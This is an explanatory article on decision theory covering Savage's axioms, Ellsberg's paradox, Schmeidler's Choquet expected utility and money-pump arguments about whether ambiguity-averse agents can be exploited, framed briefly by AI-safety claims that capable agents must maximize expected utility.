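# Choquet expected utility and ambiguity aversion: must a coherent agent maximize expected utility?

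## Expected utility, Savage's axioms and Ellsberg's urns

Choquet expected utility is a theory of choice for agents who do not know the probabilities of relevant events. The economist David Schmeidler (1989) devised it in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* for agents whose degrees of belief need not add up as probabilities do. It allows for ambiguity aversion, a preference for betting both for and against events with known probabilities over making the matching bets on events with unknown ones. Expected utility theory, which is older and still dominant, does not allow this preference. Under that theory, a rational agent has one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and one utility function over outcomes, and it picks the option with the highest average utility.

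Some writers on AI safety argue that rationality, or just the avoidance of waste, requires an agent to maximize expected utility. They say any other pattern of choice would have the agent give up things it values for nothing, so sufficiently capable AI agents will behave as expected-utility maximizers. This argument has a gap if ambiguity-averse agents waste nothing.

### States, outcomes and acts

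Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the possible states of the world, the outcomes the agent cares about, and the acts open to it. An act is defined by the outcome it gives in each state. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) use the case of John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who is deciding whether to buy extra insurance against heart disease. In one state he develops the disease within ten years, and in the other he doesn't. Suppose, using invented utilities, that going uninsured is worth 0 to him if he falls ill and 100 if he stays well, while buying the policy is worth 60 if he falls ill and 75 if he stays well.

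The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)), where P is the probability and u the utility. In May 2010, Gilboa and Marinacci looked up five online risk calculators, whose estimates for a man with John's readings ranged from 25% to 53%. If John's risk is 25%, staying uninsured has an expected utility of 75 and buying the policy 71.25, so he should stay uninsured. If it is 53%, staying uninsured has an expected utility of 47 and buying the policy about 67, so he should buy it. The formula requires a single probability, and John has no obvious way to pick one.

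### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage published the classic response in 1954, in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He started from a ranking of acts, without assuming probabilities or utilities, and laid down conditions on it. The ranking must be complete and transitive (his postulate P1). Swapping an outcome for a better one on any event the agent takes seriously must improve the act (P3). The size of the prize must not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on (P4). Two technical postulates rule out an agent who is indifferent to everything and ensure that the agent can divide the states finely enough. The remaining postulate, P2, is the sure-thing principle.

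Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet these conditions ranks acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, with a probability distribution that its preferences determine uniquely. The proof derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences between bets. If the agent would rather receive a prize when E happens than the same prize when F happens, it is taken to consider E more likely than F. The postulates guarantee that this ranking of events has the properties of a probability ordering, and dividing the states finely enough turns the ranking into numbers. Each act then amounts to a lottery with definite odds, and the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already proved for such lotteries supplies the utilities.

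Most of the weight rests on P2. Where two acts give the same outcome, that shared outcome should not affect the choice between them. Take four prize schemes that depend on a three-way election:

| Act | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holiday | car | nothing |
| 2 | car | holiday | nothing |
| 3 | holiday | car | $1,000 |
| 4 | car | holiday | $1,000 |

Acts 1 and 2 have the same outcome if C wins, and so do acts 3 and 4. The two pairs differ only in what that shared outcome is. So someone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4.

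The usual defence of P2 is to imagine learning whether C will win. If you knew that C would win, you would not care which act of a pair you held. If you knew that C would lose, the choice between 3 and 4 would be the same as the choice between 1 and 2. On this argument, you have no reason to switch in either case, so you have none when you don't know. Savage left knowledge out of the formal postulate because it would have introduced terms his system did not define. An expected-utility maximizer obeys P2 automatically, because the term for C, its probability times the utility of the shared outcome, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

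As Gilboa and Marinacci roughly put it, many economists concluded from Savage's theorem that even if you don't know the probabilities, you had better adopt some, because nothing else satisfies the axioms. Gilboa and Marinacci don't accept this. The theorem might convince John that he ought to have a probability, but it doesn't determine whether he should use 25% or 53%. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) goes further and argues that when an agent lacks the information to choose a probability distribution, admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. This is an objection to the theorem's conclusion, but someone who finds every axiom compelling must still accept that conclusion, so a critic needs a case in which one of the axioms looks wrong.

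### Acts that pay in lotteries

Schmeidler worked in a variant of Savage's framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain it with a horse race and a roulette wheel. The agent knows the odds on the wheel but not on the horses. An Anscombe–Aumann act gives, for each horse that might win, a lottery with known odds, such as "if Horse 1 wins, a 30% chance of $100". Having known odds available makes it much easier to derive probabilities for the horses than it was in Savage's framework.

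It also lets one mix acts. A half-and-half mixture of f and h gives, in every state, a 50% chance of what f gives there and a 50% chance of what h gives there. Under the key axiom, independence, for any act h, f is at least as good as g if and only if a mixture of f with h is at least as good as a mixture of g with h in the same proportion. For example, if one package gives you f on heads and the other gives you g, and both give you h on tails, your ranking of the packages should follow your ranking of f and g. Independence again yields expected utility with a single probability distribution over the states when combined with completeness, transitivity, continuity, a requirement that a state-by-state improvement never makes an act worse, and the assumption that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

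Independence implies the sure-thing principle, and the election table shows how. A half-and-half mixture of acts 1 and 4 gives an even chance of the holiday or the car if A or B wins, and an even chance of nothing or $1,000 if C wins. A half-and-half mixture of acts 2 and 3 gives the same chances. Now suppose an agent prefers act 1 to act 2.

- By independence, it prefers the mixture of 1 and 4 to the mixture of 2 and 4.
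- The mixture of 1 and 4 is the mixture of 2 and 3, so it prefers the mixture of 2 and 3 to the mixture of 2 and 4.
- By independence again, taking act 2 out of both, it prefers 3 to 4.

Machina and Siniscalchi note that anyone who violates the sure-thing principle in this setting therefore also violates independence. Schmeidler's theory accordingly weakens the independence axiom, as *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) recounts.

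### The three-colour urn

Daniel Ellsberg made the case against P2 in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. He asked readers to imagine an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You will draw one ball at random, and you choose between bets I and II and then, separately, between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
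|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No probabilities fit that pair of choices. If the utility of $100 is 1 and the utility of $0 is 0, the expected utility of each bet is the probability of winning it.

1. Bet I scores P(red) and bet II scores P(black). Preferring I to II requires P(red) > P(black).
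2. Bet III scores P(red) + P(yellow) and bet IV scores P(black) + P(yellow). Preferring IV to III requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).
3. Subtract P(yellow) from both sides: P(black) > P(red), which contradicts line 1.

Raising the yellow payoff from $0 to $100 in both I and II turns them into III and IV. Under the sure-thing principle (P2), this shared change should not affect the ranking, yet most people reverse theirs.

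Bet I offers a known chance of 1/3, while the chance of winning bet II could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Adding a win on yellow to bet II makes its chance a known 2/3, because black and yellow together make up 60 of the 90 balls. Adding the same win to bet I makes its chance unknown, somewhere between 1/3 and 1. The yellow payoff is the same in both bets, but its effect on what the agent knows about the chances depends on the rest of the bet. A defender of P2 will say that this should not matter, but someone who chooses I and IV evidently thinks that it does.

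Ellsberg reported that many of these people would still rather bet on red than on one of the uncertain colours after he removed a red ball from the urn, so their preference for red is not just a way of breaking a tie. A minority choose II and III instead, which also violates P2.

Ellsberg's other example uses two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. Most people don't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they prefer to draw from the known urn whether the prize is on red or on black. If these preferences reflect probabilities, red is more likely to be drawn from the known urn than from the unknown one, and so is black. Each urn's two probabilities must sum to 1, so adding the inequalities gives the contradiction 1 > 1. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, shows that the sure-thing principle (P2) also fails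 here if a state is a pair of draws, one from each urn. The two bets on red then differ only when the drawn colours differ, and in those states the bet on red from the known urn pays the same as the bet on black from the unknown urn. An agent who obeys P2 and prefers the known urn for red must therefore prefer the unknown urn for black.

### Why this is not risk aversion

Economists' existing theory of caution, risk aversion, does not explain the urn choices. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure $50 to a fair coin toss for $100, and expected utility represents this preference with a curved utility function, on which the second $50 adds less than the first. But the urn bets have only two prizes, $100 and $0, so only two points on the utility curve enter the calculation, and the contradiction above follows for any utilities that rank $100 above $0.

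A more radical departure from expected utility also fails to explain the urn choices. Machina and Siniscalchi discuss agents who hold ordinary probabilities but do not average utilities by them, perhaps because they care especially about certainty. Such an agent, offered two bets on the same $100, would still take the one it thought more likely to pay, so the urn choices would lead to the same contradiction. They conflict with having any single probability distribution. Simple worst-case thinking about payoffs doesn't explain them either, because every bet has $0 as its worst result and $100 as its best, and an agent who looked only at those extremes would be indifferent among the bets.

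Ellsberg attributed the difference to the information behind a probability judgement. He called this quality ambiguity, and said that it depends on the amount, type, reliability and agreement of the information. An agent knows the probabilities under risk but not under ambiguity. Risk and ambiguity can vary separately. For example, a bet on a fair coin is as risky as a bet can be but has no ambiguity.

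### A mistake, or a policy?

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage a choice problem with known odds, and Savage's answers violated his own axioms. After thinking it over, Savage reversed his choice and said that he had corrected an error. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, argues that Ellsberg framed his own challenge with this response in mind. Ellsberg wanted choices from people who understood the axioms and had reflected on how their choices conflicted with them, because only those choices would count against Savage's theory as an account of how one ought to choose.

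Ellsberg tried the urns on decision theorists. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa tended to break them but felt guilty about it. Some who broke the axioms still wished to do so after reflection, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. This informal poll of colleagues cannot show that they were right, but it makes their choices hard to attribute to confusion.

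Raiffa's guilt led him to an argument that Machina and Siniscalchi describe as the standard one. A fair coin decides which bet you hold. The first package gives you bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and the second gives you II on heads and III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should surely prefer the first package. Yet whatever ball is drawn, each package gives an even chance of $100, so the two are identical. The argument is sound if independence is. But bets II and III are ambiguous in opposite directions, and combining them cancels the ambiguity in both, so a person who dislikes ambiguity has a reason to value the second package above its parts. Raiffa's argument therefore shows that the urn choices violate independence, but not that violating it is unreasonable.

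Ellsberg thought the choices sensible, and counted himself among those who made them. He also gave a rule that produces them. The agent settles on a best-guess distribution, keeps in mind the other distributions it cannot confidently rule out, and scores each act by

ρ × (expected utility on the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility over the distributions still in play),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures its confidence in the best guess. Let the best guess be one third for each colour, allow every split of the 60 balls, set ρ at 1/4 and give $100 a utility of 6. Bets I to IV then score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which yields the common pattern. As ρ rises towards 1 the agent comes to behave as Savage would have it. Ellsberg insisted that this agent is conservative and not pessimistic. It does not expect the worst; it gives the worst some extra weight because it trusts its best guess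 so little.

Ellsberg added that the rule never produces intransitive preferences and never has the agent choose an act that another act beats in every state. The preferences are transitive because the rule assigns each act a number and ranks acts by those numbers. An act that does better than another in every state also does better on both the best guess and the worst case, so the rule ranks it higher. But Ellsberg offered a formula without axioms, so a follower of Savage could still ask what principle should replace P2.

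## Schmeidler's theory: preferences without additive probabilities

Schmeidler replaced the independence axiom with a weaker one, first in a 1982 working paper. It requires independence only among acts that cannot hedge one another.

Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) recount in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory* that Schmeidler came to his theory by thinking about coins rather than urns. Suppose one coin has been flipped many times and has landed heads about as often as tails, while another coin is untested. An agent may well judge heads and tails equally likely on both, relying on the record for the tested coin and on symmetry for the untested one. The agent then assigns each outcome a probability of 1/2 on either coin, so an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent between betting on one coin and the other. Savage himself remarked that people feel surer of some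 probability judgements than of others, but in his theory that feeling cannot affect a choice.

Schmeidler allowed an agent's probabilities to sum to less than 1. The agent might assign 1/2 to each side of the tested coin and, say, 0.4 to each side of the untested one. The two 0.4s are equal because neither side seems likelier, and the missing 0.2 reflects how little evidence the agent has. On Karni and colleagues' account, a perfectly rational agent can trust one of its probabilities more than another and act accordingly. They stress that Schmeidler was not trying to fit experimental findings or model cognitive limitations.

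A Bayesian can reply that symmetry is reason enough to assign probability 1/2. Gilboa and Marinacci grant that this is very tempting with urns, where the agent's information about the colours is completely symmetric, and they think urn examples mislead for that reason. John's heart-disease calculators give conflicting answers, and he has no such symmetry to rely on.

### Capacities and the Choquet integral

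A capacity v gives every event a number. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than a smaller event that it contains. A probability distribution must also be additive: if two events cannot both happen, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their numbers. A capacity need not be. Take this one for Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow:

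| Event | Capacity |
|---|---|
| red | 1/3 |
| black | 1/6 |
| yellow | 1/6 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/2 |
| red or yellow | 1/2 |

Black and yellow get 1/6 each but 2/3 together. Karni and colleagues treat this kind of gap, here 1/3, as a measure of ambiguity. There is no such gap for red and "black or yellow", whose chances the agent knows.

Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, points out two problems with multiplying the utility of each outcome by the capacity of the event that yields it and adding up the results: the sums can violate dominance, and they can depend on how one divides up the states. For example, an act worth 10 in every state scores 10. An act worth 12 on red, 15 on black and 18 on yellow scores only 12 × 1/3 + 15 × 1/6 + 18 × 1/6 = 9.5, although it is better whatever ball comes out. If one goes colour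 by colour for every act, the sure 10 scores 6⅔, but it scores 10 again if one lumps black and yellow together as "not red".

The mathematician Gustave Choquet had found a way round this in the early 1950s. Schmeidler reinvented it and only later learned of Choquet's work. Rank the states from the best outcome to the worst, so that their utilities run u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₙ. The Choquet integral starts from the worst utility, which the agent is sure to get, and adds each step up from there, multiplied by the capacity of doing at least that well:

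uₙ + (uₙ₋₁ − uₙ) × v(s₁ or … or sₙ₋₁) + … + (u₁ − u₂) × v(s₁)

The act worth 12, 15 and 18 now scores 12 + 3 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6 = 14.5, which is above the sure 10. Improving an act in some state never lowers its score, so the agent respects dominance. If the capacity is additive, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Choquet expected utility (CEU) ranks acts by this number. Let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0. Each of Ellsberg's bets is then worth the capacity of the event on which it wins:

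- Bet I, on red, is worth 1/3.
- Bet II, on black, is worth 1/6.
- Bet III, on red or yellow, is worth 1/2.
- Bet IV, on black or yellow, is worth 2/3.

The agent prefers I to II and IV to III, which is the common pattern. Ellsberg's own rule gives the same four values if the best guess assigns each colour a probability of a third, every split of the 60 balls is considered possible, and ρ is 1/2. The two methods agree on every act that depends on this urn. So, at least in this case, Schmeidler's axioms provide the foundation that Ellsberg's formula lacked.

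With only two prizes, it is easy to miss how much the ranking of the states matters. Consider two acts with three outcomes each, written in utilities:

| | Black | Red | Yellow | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act f | 12 | 6 | 0 | |
| weights for f | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Act g | 0 | 6 | 12 | |
| weights for g | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4 |

The weight of a state is the capacity of the event that the agent does at least as well as in that state, minus the capacity of the event that it does strictly better. Black has a weight of 1/6 when it is the best state and 1/2 when it is the worst. The weight changes because black's rank changes, not because the agent thinks there are more black balls when black is bad for it. Its capacity is the same in both rows. Gilboa takes the lesson of Ellsberg's urns to be that the same event can carry different weights depending on which other events are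 better or worse than it.

### Schmeidler's theorem

The theorem concerns Anscombe–Aumann acts, which assign each state a lottery with known odds. Schmeidler calls two acts comonotonic if no state is better than another under one act and worse under the other. He proved that the following five axioms on an agent's preferences yield CEU.

1. **Weak order.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
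2. **Continuity.** If it prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
3. **Monotonicity.** If f gives something at least as good as g does in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
4. **Non-degeneracy.** The agent is not indifferent among all acts.
5. **Comonotonic independence.** If it prefers f to g, and f, g and h are comonotonic with one another, then it prefers a mixture of f with h to a mixture of g with h in the same proportion.

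The first four are also axioms of expected utility in this setting. The preferences determine the capacity uniquely and the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

The proof starts with constant acts, which give the same lottery in every state. These are comonotonic with every other act, so full independence holds among them, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function for lotteries. For any act, continuity guarantees a constant act that the agent likes equally, and the utility of that constant act becomes the value of the original. The capacity of an event is the value of a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Finally, one splits each act into a stack of bets. Act f above is a bet of 6 on black plus a bet of 6 on "red or black". Stacked bets are comonotonic, so comonotonic independence makes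 their values additive, and the value of f is the sum 6 × 1/6 + 6 × 1/2 = 4, which is its Choquet integral.

The restriction to comonotonic acts retains independence in exactly the cases where mixing cannot hedge. Suppose the agent, who prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, mixes each of them half and half with a bet on yellow. The red mixture gives an even chance of $100 if the ball is red or yellow, and is worth 1/4. The black mixture gives an even chance of $100 if the ball is black or yellow, and is worth 1/3. The preference reverses because, as in Ellsberg's bets III and IV, adding yellow removes the ambiguity from the black bet and makes the red one ambiguous.

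Now mix both bets with a bet on "red or black" instead. Neither mixture is a hedge, since the added bet wins whenever the red bet or the black bet does. The mixtures are worth 5/12 and 1/3, and the original ranking stands. (The red and black bets are not comonotonic with each other, as axiom 5 strictly requires, but *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* notes that one can drop that part of the requirement.)

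The same paper also examines the opposite restriction, imposing independence only where the acts in a mixture are anticomonotonic, meaning that they never rank two states in the same order, so that mixing them hedges as much as possible. This restriction was expected to give another route to CEU, but it gives full expected utility. A defender of expected utility therefore has to defend independence only for these mixtures, but they are the cases in which an ambiguity-averse agent has the clearest reason to reject it.

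### Gilboa's version of Savage

Schmeidler started from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, so his theorem relies on lotteries whose odds the agent takes as given. Someone who thinks all probability is subjective may object to those lotteries. Gilboa, who calls objective probability a controversial concept, avoided them and derived CEU by weakening Savage's postulates.

Gilboa's substitute for the sure-thing principle, P2*, concerns improvements to acts. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two acts and can improve either the first on event A or the second on event B, in each case from one given outcome to a better one. If it prefers the improvement on A, it seems to give A more weight. Under P2*, the agent must not reverse that preference when it is offered the same two improvements to another pair of acts between which it is indifferent. The axiom applies only if the acts that involve A are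 comonotonic with one another, and likewise the acts that involve B. Without that restriction, and for acts with finitely many outcomes, P2* is equivalent to Savage's P2 and P4 combined.

Gilboa kept Savage's first postulate, that preferences are complete and transitive. He had to weaken P3 as well, because it implies that adding an event the agent takes seriously to a disjoint event always makes the combined event more likely, and some reasonable capacities break that rule. He also needed at least three different outcomes, where Savage needed two, and stronger continuity assumptions. Almost none of Savage's proofs carried over. Gilboa again obtained a unique capacity and a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, which shows that CEU does not depend on having roulette wheels in the model.

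### Hedging, convex capacities and worst cases

Schmeidler's five axioms leave open whether the agent likes or dislikes ambiguity. A further condition, uncertainty aversion, settles this by requiring that an agent who is indifferent between two acts find any mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, acts f and g in the table above are each worth 4, but a half-and-half mixture of them has an expected utility of 6 in every state and so is worth 6.

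For a CEU agent, uncertainty aversion is equivalent to having a convex capacity, one for which

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B. To see why a liking for hedges implies this, imagine holding a bet on A and a bet on B, each with a prize worth 1. Together they pay 2 if both events happen and 1 if only one does, just as a bet on "A or B" and a bet on "A and B" would. The latter two bets are comonotonic, so the package is worth the left-hand side of the inequality. An agent who likes hedges values the package at no less than the sum of its parts, v(A) + v(B). (Uncertainty aversion covers only acts that the agent likes equally, but a sure bonus can even up any two acts without creating a hedge.)

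The converse uses the core of the capacity, which is the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much as the capacity does. In the urn, red must have probability at least 1/3 and "black or yellow" at least 2/3, so P(red) is exactly 1/3. P(black) must be at least 1/6, and it can be at most 1/2 because "red or yellow" must have probability at least 1/2. The core therefore corresponds to urns with 15 to 45 black balls.

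Schmeidler showed that when a capacity is convex, the Choquet integral of an act equals its lowest expected utility over the core. The expected utility of act f is 12 × P(black) + 2, which is lowest when P(black) is 1/6, giving 4 again. An agent who ranks acts by their worst case will favor hedges, because the worst case for a mixture of two acts is a single distribution, which is rarely the worst for both acts.

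Maxmin expected utility (MEU) ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave it its own axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They require independence only when the act mixed in is constant, which is weaker than comonotonic independence, and they add uncertainty aversion. They suggest that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than with an arbitrary one, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences. MEU and CEU coincide when the capacity is convex and its core is the agent's set of distributions. But some sets of distributions are not the core of any convex capacity, so some MEU agents are not CEU agents.

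The core also shows why a capacity is hard to read as a record of evidence. The agent's information allows anything from 0 to 60 black balls, but its core runs only from 15 to 45. With the same information, a more timid agent could have a wider core and a bolder one a narrower core. We cannot tell from an agent's choices alone whether it thinks the extreme urns are unlikely or just minds them less, so a capacity combines a judgement about the evidence with an attitude towards it.

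CEU can also model agents who seek ambiguity, which MEU cannot. If we raise the values of black and yellow to 1/2 each and those of the two pairs containing red to 5/6, leaving the rest of the table unchanged, the agent prefers the bet on black to the bet on red, and the bet on "red or yellow" to the bet on "black or yellow". Chen and Schonger (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion with Three Outcomes*, cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy in which half the subjects were ambiguity-averse and 35% were ambiguity-seeking.

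### Machina's counterexamples

CEU drops independence only where mixing can hedge, and Mark Machina found cases where what remains looks too strict. One example in Machina (2009), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms*, uses an urn with 101 balls. In colours, 50 of them are red or black and 51 are green or yellow, with both splits unknown. The agent chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

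| Act | Red | Black | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| B | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| C | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| D | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

Act A has known odds, since exactly 50 of the 101 balls pay $8,000. Act B has unknown odds but a slight advantage, because its $8,000 falls partly on the larger group. An ambiguity-averse agent might well choose A. But C and D are both ambiguous, so the same agent might choose D because of the extra ball.

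A CEU agent cannot do this. A and B both guarantee $4,000, and they differ only in the event on which they pay at least $8,000, which is "red or black" for A and "red or green" for B. C and D also differ only in that respect, since both pay at least $4,000 on the same three colours and $12,000 on red alone. Both choices therefore depend on whether v(red or black) is greater than v(red or green), so an agent who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. Machina traces the problem to a form of separability between events that CEU partly inherits from expected utility. The example suggests that CEU is too narrow to cover every sensible way of disliking ambiguity, but it does not show that CEU agents are incoherent.

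Chen and Schonger tested a later example from Machina (2014) that fits the three-colour urn. One act pays $100 on red, $0 on black and $c on yellow, where the subject is indifferent between $c for certain and an even chance of $100. The other pays $0 on red, $c on black and $100 on yellow. Both acts are worth 5/12 under the capacity used above, so a CEU agent is indifferent between them. MEU and two other leading theories of ambiguity also predict indifference. Machina conjectured that ambiguity-averse people might prefer the second act, where the ambiguity is between the two higher prizes.

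Subjects tended to prefer the first. In two online sessions, which replaced $c$ with the even chance itself, 58% of 213 participants and 64% of 432 chose the act with its ambiguity among the lower prizes. In a laboratory session at ETH Zurich, where subjects could say they were indifferent, only 12 of 91 did. But Chen and Schonger also show that independence alone implies indifference here. An expected-utility maximizer who gives red a probability of 1/3 is indifferent too, whatever it believes about black and yellow. The result is therefore as much evidence against expected utility as a description of these subjects as it is against CEU. Chen and Schonger add that earlier studies of Machina's 2009 examples, by Baillon and colleagues and by L'Haridon and Placido, are also evidence against many theories built on Anscombe and Aumann's framework.

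Uzi Segal's 1987 model does better. It treats an ambiguous bet as a two-stage lottery, first over the make-up of the urn and then over the draw, and its agents do not combine the stages into a single probability. Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*, show that the model can accommodate all of Machina's cases. Chen and Schonger found that it also fits the direction of their subjects' preferences if one assumes that people are especially averse to disappointment.

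Other theorists have kept the Choquet integral but relaxed Schmeidler's other assumptions. His agents still maximize expected utility when they know the odds, so his theorem cannot accommodate the typical choices in the Allais paradox. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (van Oosten and Wang, 2025) uses a Savage framework to axiomatize a more general model, where the weight of an outcome can depend on its rank even when the probabilities are known.

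## Whether ambiguity-averse agents can be exploited

In a single choice, a CEU agent never picks an act that is worse in every state than another available act, because the Choquet integral respects dominance. If the agent judges each trade by its effect on its total holdings and learns nothing between trades, a series of trades cannot leave it worse off in every state either, because it likes its holdings after each trade at least as much as those it had before.

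An ambiguity-averse agent seems exploitable if one adds up bets that it judged separately. Ellsberg's urn contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio. An agent whose utility is linear in money and that gives each colour a capacity of 0.4 values a ticket paying $100 on red at $40, and a ticket paying $100 on black at the same amount. It therefore prefers $41 to either ticket. But two payments of $41 total $82, while the two tickets together pay $100 for certain.

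Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book argument for additive probabilities rules out this pattern. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch Books*, restate his principle as a condition on preferences, with no bookmaker and no sequence of moves. They show that restricting the principle to comonotonic bets allows non-additive probabilities and leads to the rank-dependent weighting that CEU uses. The restricted principle doesn't apply to the red and black tickets because they hedge each other. The agent also loses nothing here, because if it owned both tickets, it would value the pair at $100 and refuse to sell it for $82.

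The critics therefore rely on sequences of choices in which the agent learns something along the way. Rabinowicz, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes the general aim of such arguments as finding a decision problem in which the agent acts to its own guaranteed disadvantage against a bookie who knows no more than it does.

### A money pump from 2026

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, give the most general argument of this kind. A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent gives up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free. In Ellsberg's two-urn example, suppose the agent draws one ball from the known urn and one from the unknown urn. Four tickets pay as follows:

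| Ticket | Both red | Both black | Known urn red, unknown urn black | Known urn black, unknown urn red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-red | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Unknown-red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Known-black | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Unknown-black | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Elga and Gustafsson assume the following about the agent:

- It prefers known-red to unknown-red and known-black to unknown-black.
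- Its preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so when it learns something. Its preferences over outcomes don't change.
- Once it learns that an event has happened, only the outcomes in the remaining states affect its preferences between acts. They call this Learning Elimination.
- A penalty always makes an act worse, but a small enough penalty never overturns a strict preference.
- It knows all this about itself, and it is sophisticated, meaning that it predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.

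The argument doesn't depend on capacities or sets of probability distributions, so it applies to CEU, MEU and any future theory that meets the listed conditions. It also applies to ambiguity-seeking agents if the roles of the two urns are swapped.

Now suppose the agent learns whether the two draws match. If they do, known-red and unknown-red pay the same in both remaining states, so it is indifferent between them. It is likewise indifferent between the two black tickets. If the draws don't match, known-red pays exactly when unknown-black does, and unknown-red pays exactly when known-black does. That leaves two cases:

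- The agent, on learning of a mismatch, finds unknown-red at least as good as known-red. Its initial preference for known-red then disappears whichever news it gets.
- It still prefers known-red to unknown-red. Then it must also prefer unknown-black to known-black, because those two tickets now pay the same as the first pair. Its initial preference for known-black disappears whichever news it gets.

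So the agent can predict that, whatever it hears, it will abandon one of its two preferences. It can't avoid this by treating a mismatch as impossible, because then it would have been indifferent between known-red and unknown-red from the start.

The preference disappears because the news makes the known urn's odds ambiguous. At first the chance of red from that urn is 1/2. If the draws match, its ball is red exactly when the other ball is, so the chance becomes the unknown share of red balls in the other urn. If they differ, it becomes the share of black balls. Suppose the agent thinks the unknown urn could have anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls out of 100, judges tickets by the worst case, and updates separately for each possible composition. Known-red is worth $50 to it before the news and $40 afterwards, whether or not the draws match.

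The pump works like this:

1. The agent holds a known-red ticket that carries a $1 charge, so its holding is worth $49.
2. It may pay another $1, which reduces the holding to $48 and ends the sequence.
3. If it doesn't pay, it learns whether the draws match and may then swap its ticket for an unknown-red one without a charge.

After either piece of news, the two tickets are equally good apart from the charge, so the agent would swap. But before the news, it values an unknown-red ticket at only $40. Because it foresees the swap, it pays to avoid the news, which leaves it with a holding worth $48 rather than $40. It could have kept its $49 holding by turning down both offers. On these figures, it would pay up to $9 to avoid the news.

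An agent that doesn't look ahead does no better. Suppose it starts with an unknown-red ticket and $1, which together are worth $41 to it. It trades them for the known-red ticket with the $1 charge, which is worth $49 to it. After the news, it trades that for a plain unknown-red ticket, so it ends up with the same kind of ticket it started with and $1 less.

Earlier arguments needed stronger assumptions. As Elga and Gustafsson describe it, Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 argument relied on lotteries with externally given odds and on a strong form of backward induction. The agent had to assume that it would choose rationally even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. The game theorist Ken Binmore thought this assumption dubious. In the new money pump, paying ends the sequence, so the agent only has to predict what it would do after a rational refusal.

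Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed in 1993 that an agent must have ordinary probabilities if it is dynamically consistent and satisfies a version of Savage's axioms without the sure-thing principle. A dynamically consistent agent still prefers, when the time comes, the plan it judged best at the start. But their axioms included Savage's P4, which Elga and Gustafsson don't need. A critic who thinks beliefs may reasonably depend on the size of the prize could reject P4, and with it Epstein and Le Breton's conclusion.

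They leave out agents who avoid ambiguity only to break exact ties, since even the smallest penalty would outweigh that preference. They don't count such agents as ambiguity-averse, because some expected-utility maximizers behave the same way.

### Unwanted information and sunk costs

Economists had argued over similar examples in 2009. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of the article that started the exchange, Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, which counts a choice as rational if the agent doesn't regret it after seeing it analyzed. They think Ellsberg's choices fail this test once people see what the same preferences lead to over time.

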